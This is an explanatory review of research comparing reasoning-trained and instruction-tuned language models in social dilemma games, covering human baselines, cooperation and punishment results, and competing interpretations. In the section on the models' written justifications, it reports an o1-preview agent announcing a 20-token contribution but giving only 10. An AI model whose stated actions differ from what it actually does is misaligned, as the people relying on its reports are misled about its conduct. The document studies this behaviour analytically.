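# Do reasoning-trained language models behave differently from instruction-tuned models in social and multi-agent settings?

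## Reasoning training, instruction tuning and the games used to compare them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies now use these models as agents that buy, negotiate and share tasks with people and with one another, so it matters how the models treat those they deal with. Since 2024 developers have also trained many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, mainly to improve their mathematics and code. Researchers disagree about whether this training also changes how a model behaves towards others, such as whether it shares, stays loyal to a partner, punishes a cheat or gives way to a majority. Some find that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Others think it makes them follow incentives more closely, whether or not those incentives favour cooperation. Still others hold that the developer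 and the model version matter more than the reasoning does. Most of the evidence comes from short games that economists first designed for human subjects.

### From pretraining to reasoning

Reasoning-trained and instruction-tuned models both start with pretraining. A developer feeds the network a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce five more, because its training text includes documents such as exam papers, where one question follows another.

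An *instruction-tuned model* is trained to follow instructions and answer directly, without a long separate stage of thinking. The developer first trains it on example requests paired with good replies. Then people, or another model standing in for them, pick the better reply in each pair. A second network learns to predict those picks, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushes the language model towards replies that the second network scores highly. Researchers call this last step reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is one of the ways a developer's preferences about manners and conduct enter the model.

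Reasoning training applies reinforcement learning again, with a different source of reward. The developer gathers problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing some working and then a final answer, and the program checks the answers. Training then updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Usually nobody grades the working itself, but it changes because some ways of working reach the right answer more often. Over many repetitions of this cycle, models learn to write longer working, check it, and abandon approaches that fail. The working is called the *chain of thought*, and a model trained this way is a *reasoning-trained model*.

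Reasoning-trained models have generally been instruction-tuned as well, so reasoning training is an addition to instruction tuning rather than an alternative to it. Practice on equations involves no second player, so any change it causes in how a model divides money with a stranger is a side effect.

By late 2026, frontier models without any trained reasoning are hard to find. Instead, users get a *thinking mode*, a setting that turns the trained reasoning on or off or controls how much of it the model does. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 all offer such a setting. Current comparisons are therefore often between two settings of the same model.

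### Four comparisons under one name

Papers on this subject tend to compare "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models. These terms cover four different kinds of experiment, which hold different things fixed.

The easiest comparison to run needs no reasoning-trained model. A researcher prompts an instruction-tuned model to work through a decision in steps and compares its choices with those it makes without that prompt. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which split a decision into as many as fifteen sub-problems before choosing. In another condition, it made a choice, reassessed it, and chose again. The weights and the game stay the same, and only the text the model works from changes. That text can differ in content as well as length, however. In one trial, the five steps GPT-4o wrote for itself ended with considering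 uncertainty and ensuring self-interest.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off also keeps developer, version and training history constant. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, as part of a battery of 38 games. The prompts and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) were identical, but the output limit was 4,096 tokens for standard models and 16,384 for thinking ones. A model with thinking switched off has also still had reasoning training, so it is not necessarily equivalent to an instruction-tuned model.

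A third kind of study compares two separate models from the same developer. Li and Shirado paired GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash with its Thinking version, and DeepSeek's V3 with R1. Affonso's set includes the DeepSeek pair too. The models in each pair are close in date, but how much else they share depends on the pair. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained base as V3, whereas OpenAI has published no comparable account of GPT-4o and o1. Outside games, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares models from the same series on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. The reasoning models had a clear advantage on one benchmark, ToMBench, but scored lower in every pairing on another, ToMATO.

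The last type of comparison is across model generations. De Melo and colleagues ran one experiment on Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and a second on Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, calling the older set non-reasoning and the newer set reasoning. The developers and experimental design match, but de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models also differ in training data, RLHF procedures, scale and safety tuning. A drop in cooperation from GPT-4o to o1 is a different finding from a drop between two settings of one Claude model, even when both papers attribute the drop to "reasoning".

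### The rules of the games

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Economists write the four possible payoffs as T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating alone), with T > R > P > S. Affonso's version uses 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection is thus a *dominant strategy*: it pays more than the alternative whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would have had 3. Any situation with this shape, where each participant gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does, is a *social dilemma*. The usual measure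 of behaviour in one is the *cooperation rate*, the share of decisions that benefit the partner or the group. (Affonso labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" does not do the work.)

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each player holds some money and decides how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, whoever contributed. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a review of the human experiments, gives the payoff to player *i* as

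*pᵢ = e − cᵢ + m(c₁ + … + cₙ)*

where *e* is the starting sum, *cᵢ* is what player *i* contributes, and *m* is what each player gets back for every unit in the pot. The game is a dilemma when *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1. Below 1, a contributor gets back less than each unit cost. Above 1/*n*, the group as a whole gets back more.

Take four players with 100 points each, and let the experimenter double the pot. A contribution of 100 becomes 200, which splits into four shares of 50, so *m* is 0.5 and the giver recovers half of what the gift cost. If each player must either give everything or keep everything, the payoffs are these:

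| Other players who give | Payoff from keeping 100 | Payoff from giving 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 250 | 200 |

In every row, a player earns 50 more by keeping than by giving, so keeping is the dominant strategy in a single round. But if all four players keep, they end with 100 each, compared with 200 each if they all give. The player in the bottom row who keeps the 100 and ends with 250 is *free riding*, which means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing nothing. The three givers end with 150 each.

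In two further games, the players have different roles. In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give another, who has no say. The selfish choice is to give nothing, but people often give something. A meta-analysis of 616 such experiments, cited by Capraro, puts the average gift at 28.3 per cent, with most people clustering at nothing or half. In the *ultimatum game*, the first player proposes a split, and if the second refuses it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so one who refuses is giving up money to hurt someone who has been unfair. This is called *costly punishment*, and Li and Shirado also measure it in two other games. In second-party punishment, a player can give up money to reduce the payoff of someone who failed to cooperate with that player. In third-party punishment, the punisher has only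 seen this happen to someone else. Punishment creates its own dilemma, because everyone gains when cheats expect a penalty, but each person would rather let others pay for it.

Human results in these games provide a baseline for comparing models. According to the meta-analyses that Affonso cites, people cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, contribute an average of 37.7 per cent of their money in public goods games, and offer about 40 per cent in ultimatum games. A model that always defects therefore behaves as game theory predicts but unlike most groups of people, and it can look sensible or antisocial depending on whether a researcher compares it with the theory or with people.

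### What repetition changes

All of this assumes that the players meet only once. If the four players in the example meet repeatedly, the other three might give until someone refuses and then stop for good. A player who holds back then gets 250 points instead of 200 in that round, but 100 instead of 200 in every later round. Over two rounds, holding back at the start earns 350 points, while giving both times earns 400. When nobody knows how long the game will last, giving is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one in three, because the expected later losses then outweigh the immediate gain of 50 points. So a player who wants only money may do best by cooperating, provided that the others respond to what it does.

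This changes when players know which round is the last. In the last of ten rounds, there is no future cooperation to protect, and keeping the money earns 50 more, just as in a single game. If everyone expects everyone to keep the money in round ten, cooperating in round nine protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is *backward induction*, and it predicts no cooperation at all among players who are sure of one another's rationality. Human subjects, however, typically still cooperate at a rate of 10 to 20 per cent in the final round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length, although their cooperation declines over the game.

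Experiments differ in whether they tell models how many rounds a game will last. Affonso's prompts state the total. Li and Shirado's prompt says only that future interactions are uncertain, partly to avoid a rush to defect at the end and partly because the models' training data may include research on the benefits of cooperation in repeated games. Low cooperation may be a sound strategy when the ending is announced, but it can reduce the player's earnings in an open-ended game with partners who reciprocate.

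### Spontaneous giving and calculated greed

The suspicion that reasoning might make an agent less generous comes from a study of humans, Rand, Greene and Nowak's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), whose title Li and Shirado borrowed for their work on language models. Across ten studies with economic games, people who decided faster cooperated more. Because this was only a correlation, Rand, Greene and Nowak also manipulated how people decided. Forcing people to decide quickly raised contributions, while making them wait and reflect lowered them. People prompted to trust their intuitions also contributed more than people prompted to reflect.

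Their explanation later became known as the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life, people mostly deal with others they will meet again, and cooperating tends to benefit them, so it becomes a habit. They bring this habit to a one-off anonymous game in a laboratory, and only on reflection do they notice that nobody can retaliate.

The best-known test of the idea used almost the same public goods game as the example above. Four students each had $4, the experimenter doubled the pot, and participants had to decide either within ten seconds or after waiting at least ten. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the test in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, using a protocol that Rand had helped to prepare. Time pressure changed contributions by −0.37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. By the same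 calculation, the hurried group in the original data contributed 8.6 points more, but that interval also includes zero.

Much of the dispute since then is about how to treat participants who miss the deadline. In the replication, 65.9 per cent of the hurried participants took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5 per cent of the others failed to wait. Excluding everyone who broke the rule, as the original analysis did, restores the effect, at 10.37 points compared with 15.31 in 2012. But this removes slow deciders from the hurried group and leaves them in the other. If slow deciders are less generous to begin with, the hurried group will look more generous even when hurrying has no effect. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that this selection is the most plausible cause of the difference. They acknowledge that their own preferred analysis, which keeps everyone, can understate the effect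 of time pressure on those who complied, because about two thirds of the hurried group did not.

The hypothesis still has some support. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, Rand (2016) found that intuition favoured cooperation in games where selfishness always pays more, though the time-pressure experiments showed a gap of only 1.3 points when the analysis included every participant. In an experiment described in Capraro's 2019 review, Everett and colleagues gave people a long warm-up and a fifteen-second limit, which cut the share who missed the deadline to 2 per cent. Time pressure still raised cooperation. But Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments and traced the whole effect to those that explicitly told participants to rely on emotion, an instruction that may just reveal what the experimenter hopes to see. Rand replied that they had left out relevant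 games, and found a positive effect again after adding them back. Even supporters of the hypothesis have not replicated the effect consistently. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) found it when they presented the public goods game as a competition, but not under the standard wording.

Some researchers suspect that the average combines two kinds of people who behave differently. Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016), in *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, found that quicker decisions were associated with larger contributions among people who already valued others' welfare, but not among the self-interested. D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, had 652 people choose how to divide 96 points among four people. Among those who scored high on a questionnaire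 about taking other people's point of view, slower decisions were slightly less generous. Among low scorers, the trend was in the opposite direction but was not distinguishable from zero. Neither result shows that thinking longer changes what people choose, because hard choices also take longer. Strømland and Torsvik (2019), in *Intuitive Prosociality*, did impose time limits, using a representative sample of 1,390 Norwegians playing the dictator game. They found no overall effect and no sign that the effect varied systematically between groups.

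In a later synthesis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2024), Capraro replaces the idea of spontaneous generosity with the view that intuition favours self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so is risky for themselves), and dislike ending up with less than someone else. The evidence from humans is therefore weak grounds for expecting reasoning to make a language model selfish. If deliberation makes people less cooperative on average, the effect is probably small, and the largest direct replication did not find it.

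## The view that reasoning makes models less cooperative

Missed deadlines have been a recurring problem in the human experiments, but they don't arise with language models, so researchers can compare the same decision made with and without reasoning. In 2025, two research groups compared models with and without reasoning in social dilemmas, and both reported differences in cooperation far larger than those in the human studies.

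On this view, instruction tuning leaves a model with agreeable habits, which appear when it answers immediately. When it reasons through the payoffs first, it calculates that keeping the money earns more, and keeps it. If that is right, reasoning should lower cooperation in most games and in most developers' models, and groups of reasoning models should earn less. The experiments used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results describe an early generation of reasoning-trained models.

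### GPT-4o with and without steps

Li and Shirado first tested only GPT-4o. They ran a single-round public goods game, with four players and a doubled pot, 100 times in each condition. They report that GPT-4o gave its points away 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, the cooperation rate fell by roughly 60 per cent. With fifteen steps, the rate was 33 per cent.

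A second technique had a similar effect. GPT-4o received its first answer with the prompt "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut the cooperation rate by 57.7 per cent, to about two decisions in five.

The selfishness came from GPT-4o rather than the method, in the sense that GPT-4o wrote the step about ensuring self-interest without being told to look after itself. The researchers asked only for a certain number of steps and a conclusion, and the reflection prompt contained no such instruction either.

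The method did shape what GPT-4o wrote, though. The first of the five steps that Li and Shirado print is to clarify the objective, but the game's instructions don't give one. They describe the payoffs and leave open whether a player should aim for the most points for itself, the most for the group, or an even split. A model that has to state an objective will probably state the one that most often accompanies payoff problems in its training data, which is to maximise its own score. The remaining steps are then arithmetic, and keeping the points gives the higher score. The reflection prompt pushes the model less strongly in the same direction by asking it to consider "the outcomes".

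Li and Shirado also fixed the number of reasoning steps in advance and re-prompted GPT-4o until it wrote that many. They treat the count as a measure of how much the model deliberates, not how well. Most of the drop in cooperation happens by the fifth or sixth step, and continuing to fifteen lowers it only slightly more. This looks more like a switch to a different way of describing the problem, which five steps are enough to cause, than a gradual effect of thinking longer.

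Less stable answers could also explain the lower cooperation rates. A model that starts at 96 per cent has almost no room to become more cooperative, so anything that makes its answers less stable will lower the rate. Random answers would give 50 per cent, and the reflection result is not far below that, at around 40. Asking a model to answer again may also suggest to it that its first answer was wrong. The fifteen-step result is harder to explain this way, since 33 cooperative choices in 100 is well below the rate for random answers.

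Two controls would have helped: steps of the same length on an unrelated subject, and steps that GPT-4o had to write from the group's point of view. Without them, the experiment shows only that the reasoning GPT-4o produces by default in this game leads it to keep its points, not that reasoning of any kind would.

### Five pairs of models

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado dropped the artificial steps and compared models as their developers released them. Besides the pairs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with thinking switched off and on. Each model played six games 100 times each. Each cell in the table gives the result without reasoning, then the result with it. The dictator column shows the average gift out of 100 points, and the ultimatum column shows the smallest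 offer the model would accept. The other columns show the number of trials, out of 100, in which the model cooperated or punished.

| Pair | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
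| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

The best evidence for this view is in the first three columns, where the reasoning version is less cooperative in all fifteen comparisons. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold in every comparison except DeepSeek's prisoner's dilemma, where V3 already cooperated so rarely that there was little room for a decrease. In the same game, Gemini and Qwen3 go from nearly always cooperating to almost never cooperating.

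The size of the drop varies widely, however. With thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made four fewer cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma and six fewer in the public goods game. Both differences are statistically significant, but the model still cooperated in 93 trials out of 100. Qwen3 stopped cooperating entirely in both games. The contrast matters because these are the cleanest of the five pairs Li and Shirado tested, since each compares a single model with thinking on and off.

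DeepSeek V3 also fits this view poorly. It was not trained to reason, yet it cooperated in only 3 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 public goods games. It did give away nearly half its points in the dictator game. So a model can defect without a long chain of thought, and generosity in one game is a poor guide to cooperation in another.

Li and Shirado concede that not randomising the order of the options is a weakness in their design. In all four games with two options, the cooperative or punishing choice is Option A, so a model biased towards the first option would appear both cooperative and willing to punish. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of its 400 trials, which is what such a bias would produce, and reasoning might simply remove it. But this bias can't explain all the results. GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times in second-party punishment, and V3 chose it 3 times in the prisoner's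 dilemma. In the dictator game, models choose a number from 0 to 100 instead of a lettered option, and gifts still fell in all five pairs.

The dictator results also show that "less cooperative" can mean different things. GPT-4o split its points evenly in 99 trials. o1 gave nothing in 16 trials and seems to have split evenly in the other 84, which would produce its average of 42 and the spread around it. The reasoning versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude gave between 27.6 and 32.1 points on average. People in such experiments give about 28. These three models gave well above that without reasoning, so in this game reasoning brought them closer to the human average.

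### Punishment doesn't follow the same pattern

If reasoning made a model maximise only its own points, the model would also stop punishing. In both punishment games, the punisher gives up 6 points to take 30 from an offender, and a player who refuses an ultimatum offer gives up the points offered.

OpenAI's and Google's pairs and Qwen3 fit that prediction. All three reasoning versions punish less in both punishment games and accept lower offers in the ultimatum game, although the ultimatum differences for OpenAI and Google are too small to be statistically reliable. Li and Shirado conclude from the OpenAI pair that reasoning models enforce norms less as well as cooperate less.

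The DeepSeek and Claude models don't fit this view. Their reasoning versions punish less when they themselves are the victim, but slightly more when a stranger is, and they demand better offers in the ultimatum game. R1 never contributed to the common pot, yet it paid to punish the offender in all 100 third-party trials, and the minimum offer it would accept was more than twice V3's. A purely selfish player would not pay to punish on a stranger's behalf or turn down a low offer. R1 behaves more like someone who won't give anything away but cares a good deal about how others behave.

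Li and Shirado's abstract nonetheless describes a consistent reduction in cooperation and norm enforcement. In the results section, they are more careful and suggest that the effect on punishment may depend on the model and the game. The table supports the claim about cooperation but only part of the claim about punishment.

### Why reasoning might have this effect

In the early version of their paper, Li and Shirado guess that RLHF makes models cooperative by default because human raters prefer considerate replies. They also guess that reasoning models may be more competitive because reasoning techniques descend from work on beating human experts at zero-sum games such as poker.

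The first half of Li and Shirado's explanation is plausible and would explain why GPT-4o starts so high. The second half is weaker, since reasoning training on mathematics and code involves no opponent. A simpler guess is that such training teaches models to look for the answer that scores best under the stated rules, which in a payoff table is the selfish option. Li and Shirado did not test either half and leave the mechanism to later work.

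### Groups that can reward and punish

One-shot games leave out most of the conditions that keep people cooperating. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes some of them by adapting an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which human players could choose to play under a system of rewards and penalties.

Seven copies of a model play for fifteen rounds. At the start of each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and joins either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free group. It then decides how much to put in that group's pot, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the group's members. If all seven are in one group, a token in the pot returns about 0.23 to the agent who gave it. Each agent also has 20 more tokens, which it keeps if it is in the sanction-free group and can spend on other members if it is in the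 sanctioning group. Each token spent either rewards a member with one token or punishes a member by taking away three.

Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes anything. Agents see their own last five rounds and what the others did, but the program reshuffles the labels every round, so no agent can track a particular cheat from one round to the next. The prompts give each round's number but not the total.

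Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested nine model configurations between January and March 2025. The first four in the table are instruction-tuned models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The other five are early OpenAI reasoning models, including o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Free riding (% of decisions) | Chose sanctioning group (%) | Tokens earned per round |
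|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 99.6 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 58.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 98.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 97.5 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 70.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 42.9 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 28.0 | 39.8 |

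Every instruction-tuned model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. Llama matched the human players, who averaged 18.3 tokens, while o1-mini gave less than a third as much. DeepSeek V3 contributed steadily here but mostly defected in Li and Shirado's one-shot games.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also sort the models into four patterns by how their contributions changed over time. All four instruction-tuned models were *increasingly cooperative*. Llama, for instance, began at 10 tokens and reached 20 by the sixth round. o1-mini was *increasingly defecting*, as its contributions fell towards zero and its agents left the sanctioning group. o3-mini at low and medium effort showed *no change*, with its agents settling at about 10 tokens. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were *unstable*, and their contributions fluctuated between everything and nothing.

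"Free riders" is therefore a fair description of o1-mini and, about half the time, of o1-preview. It doesn't fit o3-mini at medium effort, whose agents all joined the sanctioning group, gave around half their tokens every round and never gave 5 or fewer. They could have given more, but none exploited the others. The evidence for the unstable pattern is also thin, because the expense led the researchers to run o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, compared with five times for the other models.

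o3-mini provides evidence against the view as well. Its average contribution went up with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, when the view predicts a fall. Its earnings went the other way. Since every token in the pot creates 0.6 of a token for the group, contributions at the high-effort level should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens a round. The agents ended up with 37, which is less than if they had all done nothing. Rewards only move tokens around, so the missing ten or so must have gone on punishment, which costs one agent a token and another three.

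That also complicates the idea that reasoning makes models reluctant to punish. All nine configurations rewarded more than they punished, whereas the human players did the opposite. But o3-mini at high effort gave 0.88 punishments for every reward and o1-mini gave 0.60, while GPT-4o gave none and Llama gave 0.06. Part of this difference arises because a group in which everyone contributes has nobody to punish.

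### What the models wrote about their choices

The models justified each decision in writing, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the justifications into fifteen types. When deciding how much to give, the increasingly cooperative models argued from cooperation in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 28.1 per cent for o1-mini. They appealed to equilibrium or rational self-interest in 3.6 per cent of cases and to the benefits of free riding in 0.1 per cent, compared with 35.9 and 28.3 per cent for o1-mini.

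One o1-mini agent started in the sanctioning group with a moderate contribution of 10 tokens, which it described as a balance between personal gain and the group project. The other members, which were copies of the same model, punished it so heavily that it finished the round with a loss of about 11 tokens. In the next round it moved to the sanction-free group, where, it wrote, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". By round six it was citing that first punishment as a reason never to go back. The agent turned to free riding in response to being punished, not by reasoning from the rules alone.

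Llama's justifications are not purely altruistic either. In round six, one agent gave all 20 tokens in order to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This reasoning is mistaken, since each token contributed returns about a quarter of a token to the giver. The agent also hoped that a large contribution would earn it rewards, which is a sounder reason. But part of an instruction-tuned model's apparent goodwill may be a failure to see that contributing leaves the giver with fewer tokens. If so, a model that reasons better would cooperate less simply because it calculates its payoff correctly.

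These texts describe the behaviour better than they explain it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grouped the models by what they did and then compared what they wrote, so agents who stopped contributing would be expected to give reasons for not contributing. Even then, the texts didn't always match the behaviour. An o1-preview agent announced a contribution of 20 tokens in the last round but contributed only 10.

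The instruction-tuned models also had to write justifications, and every model's prompt for choosing a group included the instruction to "reason deeply". So GPT-4o did some visible reasoning in this experiment, yet it contributed 13.7 tokens on average and never free rode. In Li and Shirado's one-shot game, writing a few reasoning steps was enough to make GPT-4o keep its points most of the time. The two games differ in many ways, but a written chain of thought doesn't make GPT-4o selfish in every setting.

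Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether the contrast between Llama and o1-mini depended on the settings, with one extra run for each variation. The contrast held in every version, with Llama giving between 86 and 95 per cent of its tokens and o1-mini never more than half. Recasting the game as a community project cut o1-mini's free riding from 69 to 46 per cent of decisions, so wording matters to some extent. When the multiplier was raised to 2.5, o1-mini gave less, 1.4 tokens on average, even though a player loses less by giving at a higher multiplier. A carefully calculating player would have had no reason to respond that way, but the drop could be chance, since there was only one run.

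All the reasoning models in this experiment come from OpenAI, and none has a direct counterpart among the instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI, both contributed more than any of the five reasoning configurations, so differences between developers don't fully explain the gap. But the models also differ in size and training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of reasoning.

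### Is free riding a mistake?

The most obvious objection is that keeping the points is the dominant strategy in a single round of both Li and Shirado's public goods game and their prisoner's dilemma, so a player who wants to earn the most points does best by keeping them. On this reading, the fall in cooperation from 96 per cent with GPT-4o to 20 per cent with o1, which the researchers labelled greed, reflects a better understanding of the game.

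Li and Shirado answer that the prompt leaves future interaction uncertain, so a model should allow for meeting the same players again. They also point to a further experiment over ten rounds, in which all-o1 groups earned far less than all-GPT-4o groups.

The first answer only partly supports their case. Repetition favours giving only when another round is likely enough and the other players respond to cheating, and the prompt doesn't specify either. A model can therefore guess that there will probably be one round and keep its points, or guess the opposite and give, without making an error. The experiment measures which way a model leans when the instructions don't settle the matter, rather than its competence. That is still useful to know, because instructions in ordinary use rarely settle it either.

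The second answer is better because it is based on points earned rather than norms. It establishes that keeping points is a bad policy for a group of identical agents, but not that it is bad for one agent among generous strangers. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 did earn more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. Li and Shirado note that free riders easily exploit unconditional generosity, so they don't treat GPT-4o as the ideal either and want models that avoid both extremes.

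Shirado also made a broader claim to the Pennsylvania news site TribLive, that "human reasoning is not good for cooperation", but the experiments on people don't support anything that strong.

The objection has less force against *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Suppose all seven agents are in the sanctioning group and one of them contributes nothing. It saves about 15 tokens compared with giving all 20. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18, so free riding leaves it worse off even if it cares only about its own total. Rewards can also give a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate. One o1-preview agent recalled earning 66 tokens in a round of mutual rewarding, well over the 52 that contributions alone can bring. The o1-mini groups had both tools but did poorly by the standard of self-interest, averaging 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than each of seven agents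 would average if none of them ever gave or punished.

Reasoning models are not the only ones that produce this result, though. Despite its contributions, GPT-4o mini earned less than o1-preview and less than o3-mini at low or medium effort. Among newer models, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models in one-shot games has also partly disappeared. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, finds that recent models nearly always defect when the game lacks features that support cooperation, such as repeated play or a reputation to protect. Two of these are non-reasoning models which, like DeepSeek V3 before them, made the selfish choice without a long chain of thought.

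## The view that reasoning makes models follow incentives more closely

In Li and Shirado's one-round dilemmas, a model always scored higher by keeping its points. A model would therefore keep them whether it had become more selfish or just better at working out which choice scores highest. Distinguishing between these explanations requires games in which cooperating scores higher.

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) predict from the second possibility that better reasoning should move behaviour towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. Reasoning models should defect more than other models where the payoffs favour defection, and cooperate more where they favour cooperation. A shift in the opposite direction would count against their account.

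Downes, Milletich and Hirst derive this view from a broader argument about training. A model that learns to predict text learns to describe people whose interests conflict, but it neither gains nor loses from what happens to them. They infer that it has no payoffs of its own in a game either. In their account, it starts from the behaviour that its training text makes most likely, which tends to be cooperative, and reasoning helps it act on the payoffs in the prompt. They cite work by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos on Meta's Llama-3-8B, which leaned towards cooperation after pretraining and did so less after instruction tuning. That finding covers only one model and one game, but it counts against the idea that instruction tuning is what makes models agreeable.

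The prediction is testable only if "incentive" means the points a player earns for itself. If a preference for fair outcomes also counts as an incentive, no result could contradict the prediction.

### Generous and extortionate partners

In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, each model played twenty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. The prompt described the partner as a person from an online pool, but a program chose the partner's moves.

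Half of the programs were generous, always rewarding cooperation and responding leniently to defection. The rest were extortionate, exploiting the model often and cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating. Before play, the model also learned whether its partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown, and after each round it saw a picture of the partner's face. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played each of the 18 combinations of program, reputation and face 39 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played each one ten times, with thinking set to high or above.

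| Cooperation rate (%) | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| With generous partners | 74.4 | 91.2 |
| With extortionate partners | about 20 to 26 (inferred) | 17.7 |
| With partners of good reputation | 58.5 | 61.9 |
| With partners of bad reputation | 33.4 | 41.5 |

De Melo and colleagues report a cooperation figure of 33.4 for older models facing extortionate partners, but this must be a mistake. It is identical to the bad-reputation figure, including the standard error, and it is too high to be consistent with their other averages, which imply a value between about 20 and 26.

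The 74.4 per cent in the older column also includes human players from an earlier experiment, whom the analysis treated as a fourth "model". In the final round against generous partners, people cooperated less than any of the three older models. If that was also true of earlier rounds, the older models cooperated with generous partners more than 74.4 per cent of the time, and the real difference between generations is smaller than the table shows.

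Still, the direction of the results counts against the view that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Averaged over both kinds of partner, the newer models cooperated in about 54 per cent of rounds, slightly more than the older models did. They also distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of partner. GPT-4o, one of the older models, often kept defecting against a generous partner with a bad reputation. All three newer models adjusted to the partner's actual behaviour when its reputation was misleading, although GPT-5.2 remained cautious.

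It is less clear that the newer models were following incentives when they refused to cooperate with extortionists, because refusing probably lost them points. When Press and Dyson introduced extortion strategies in 2012, they showed that over a long game the victim earns most by always cooperating, even though the extortionist earns more. For example, if an extortionist's gain over mutual defection is three times its partner's, then with the payoffs used here a partner who always cooperates averages about 3.9 points a round, compared with 3 for one who always defects.

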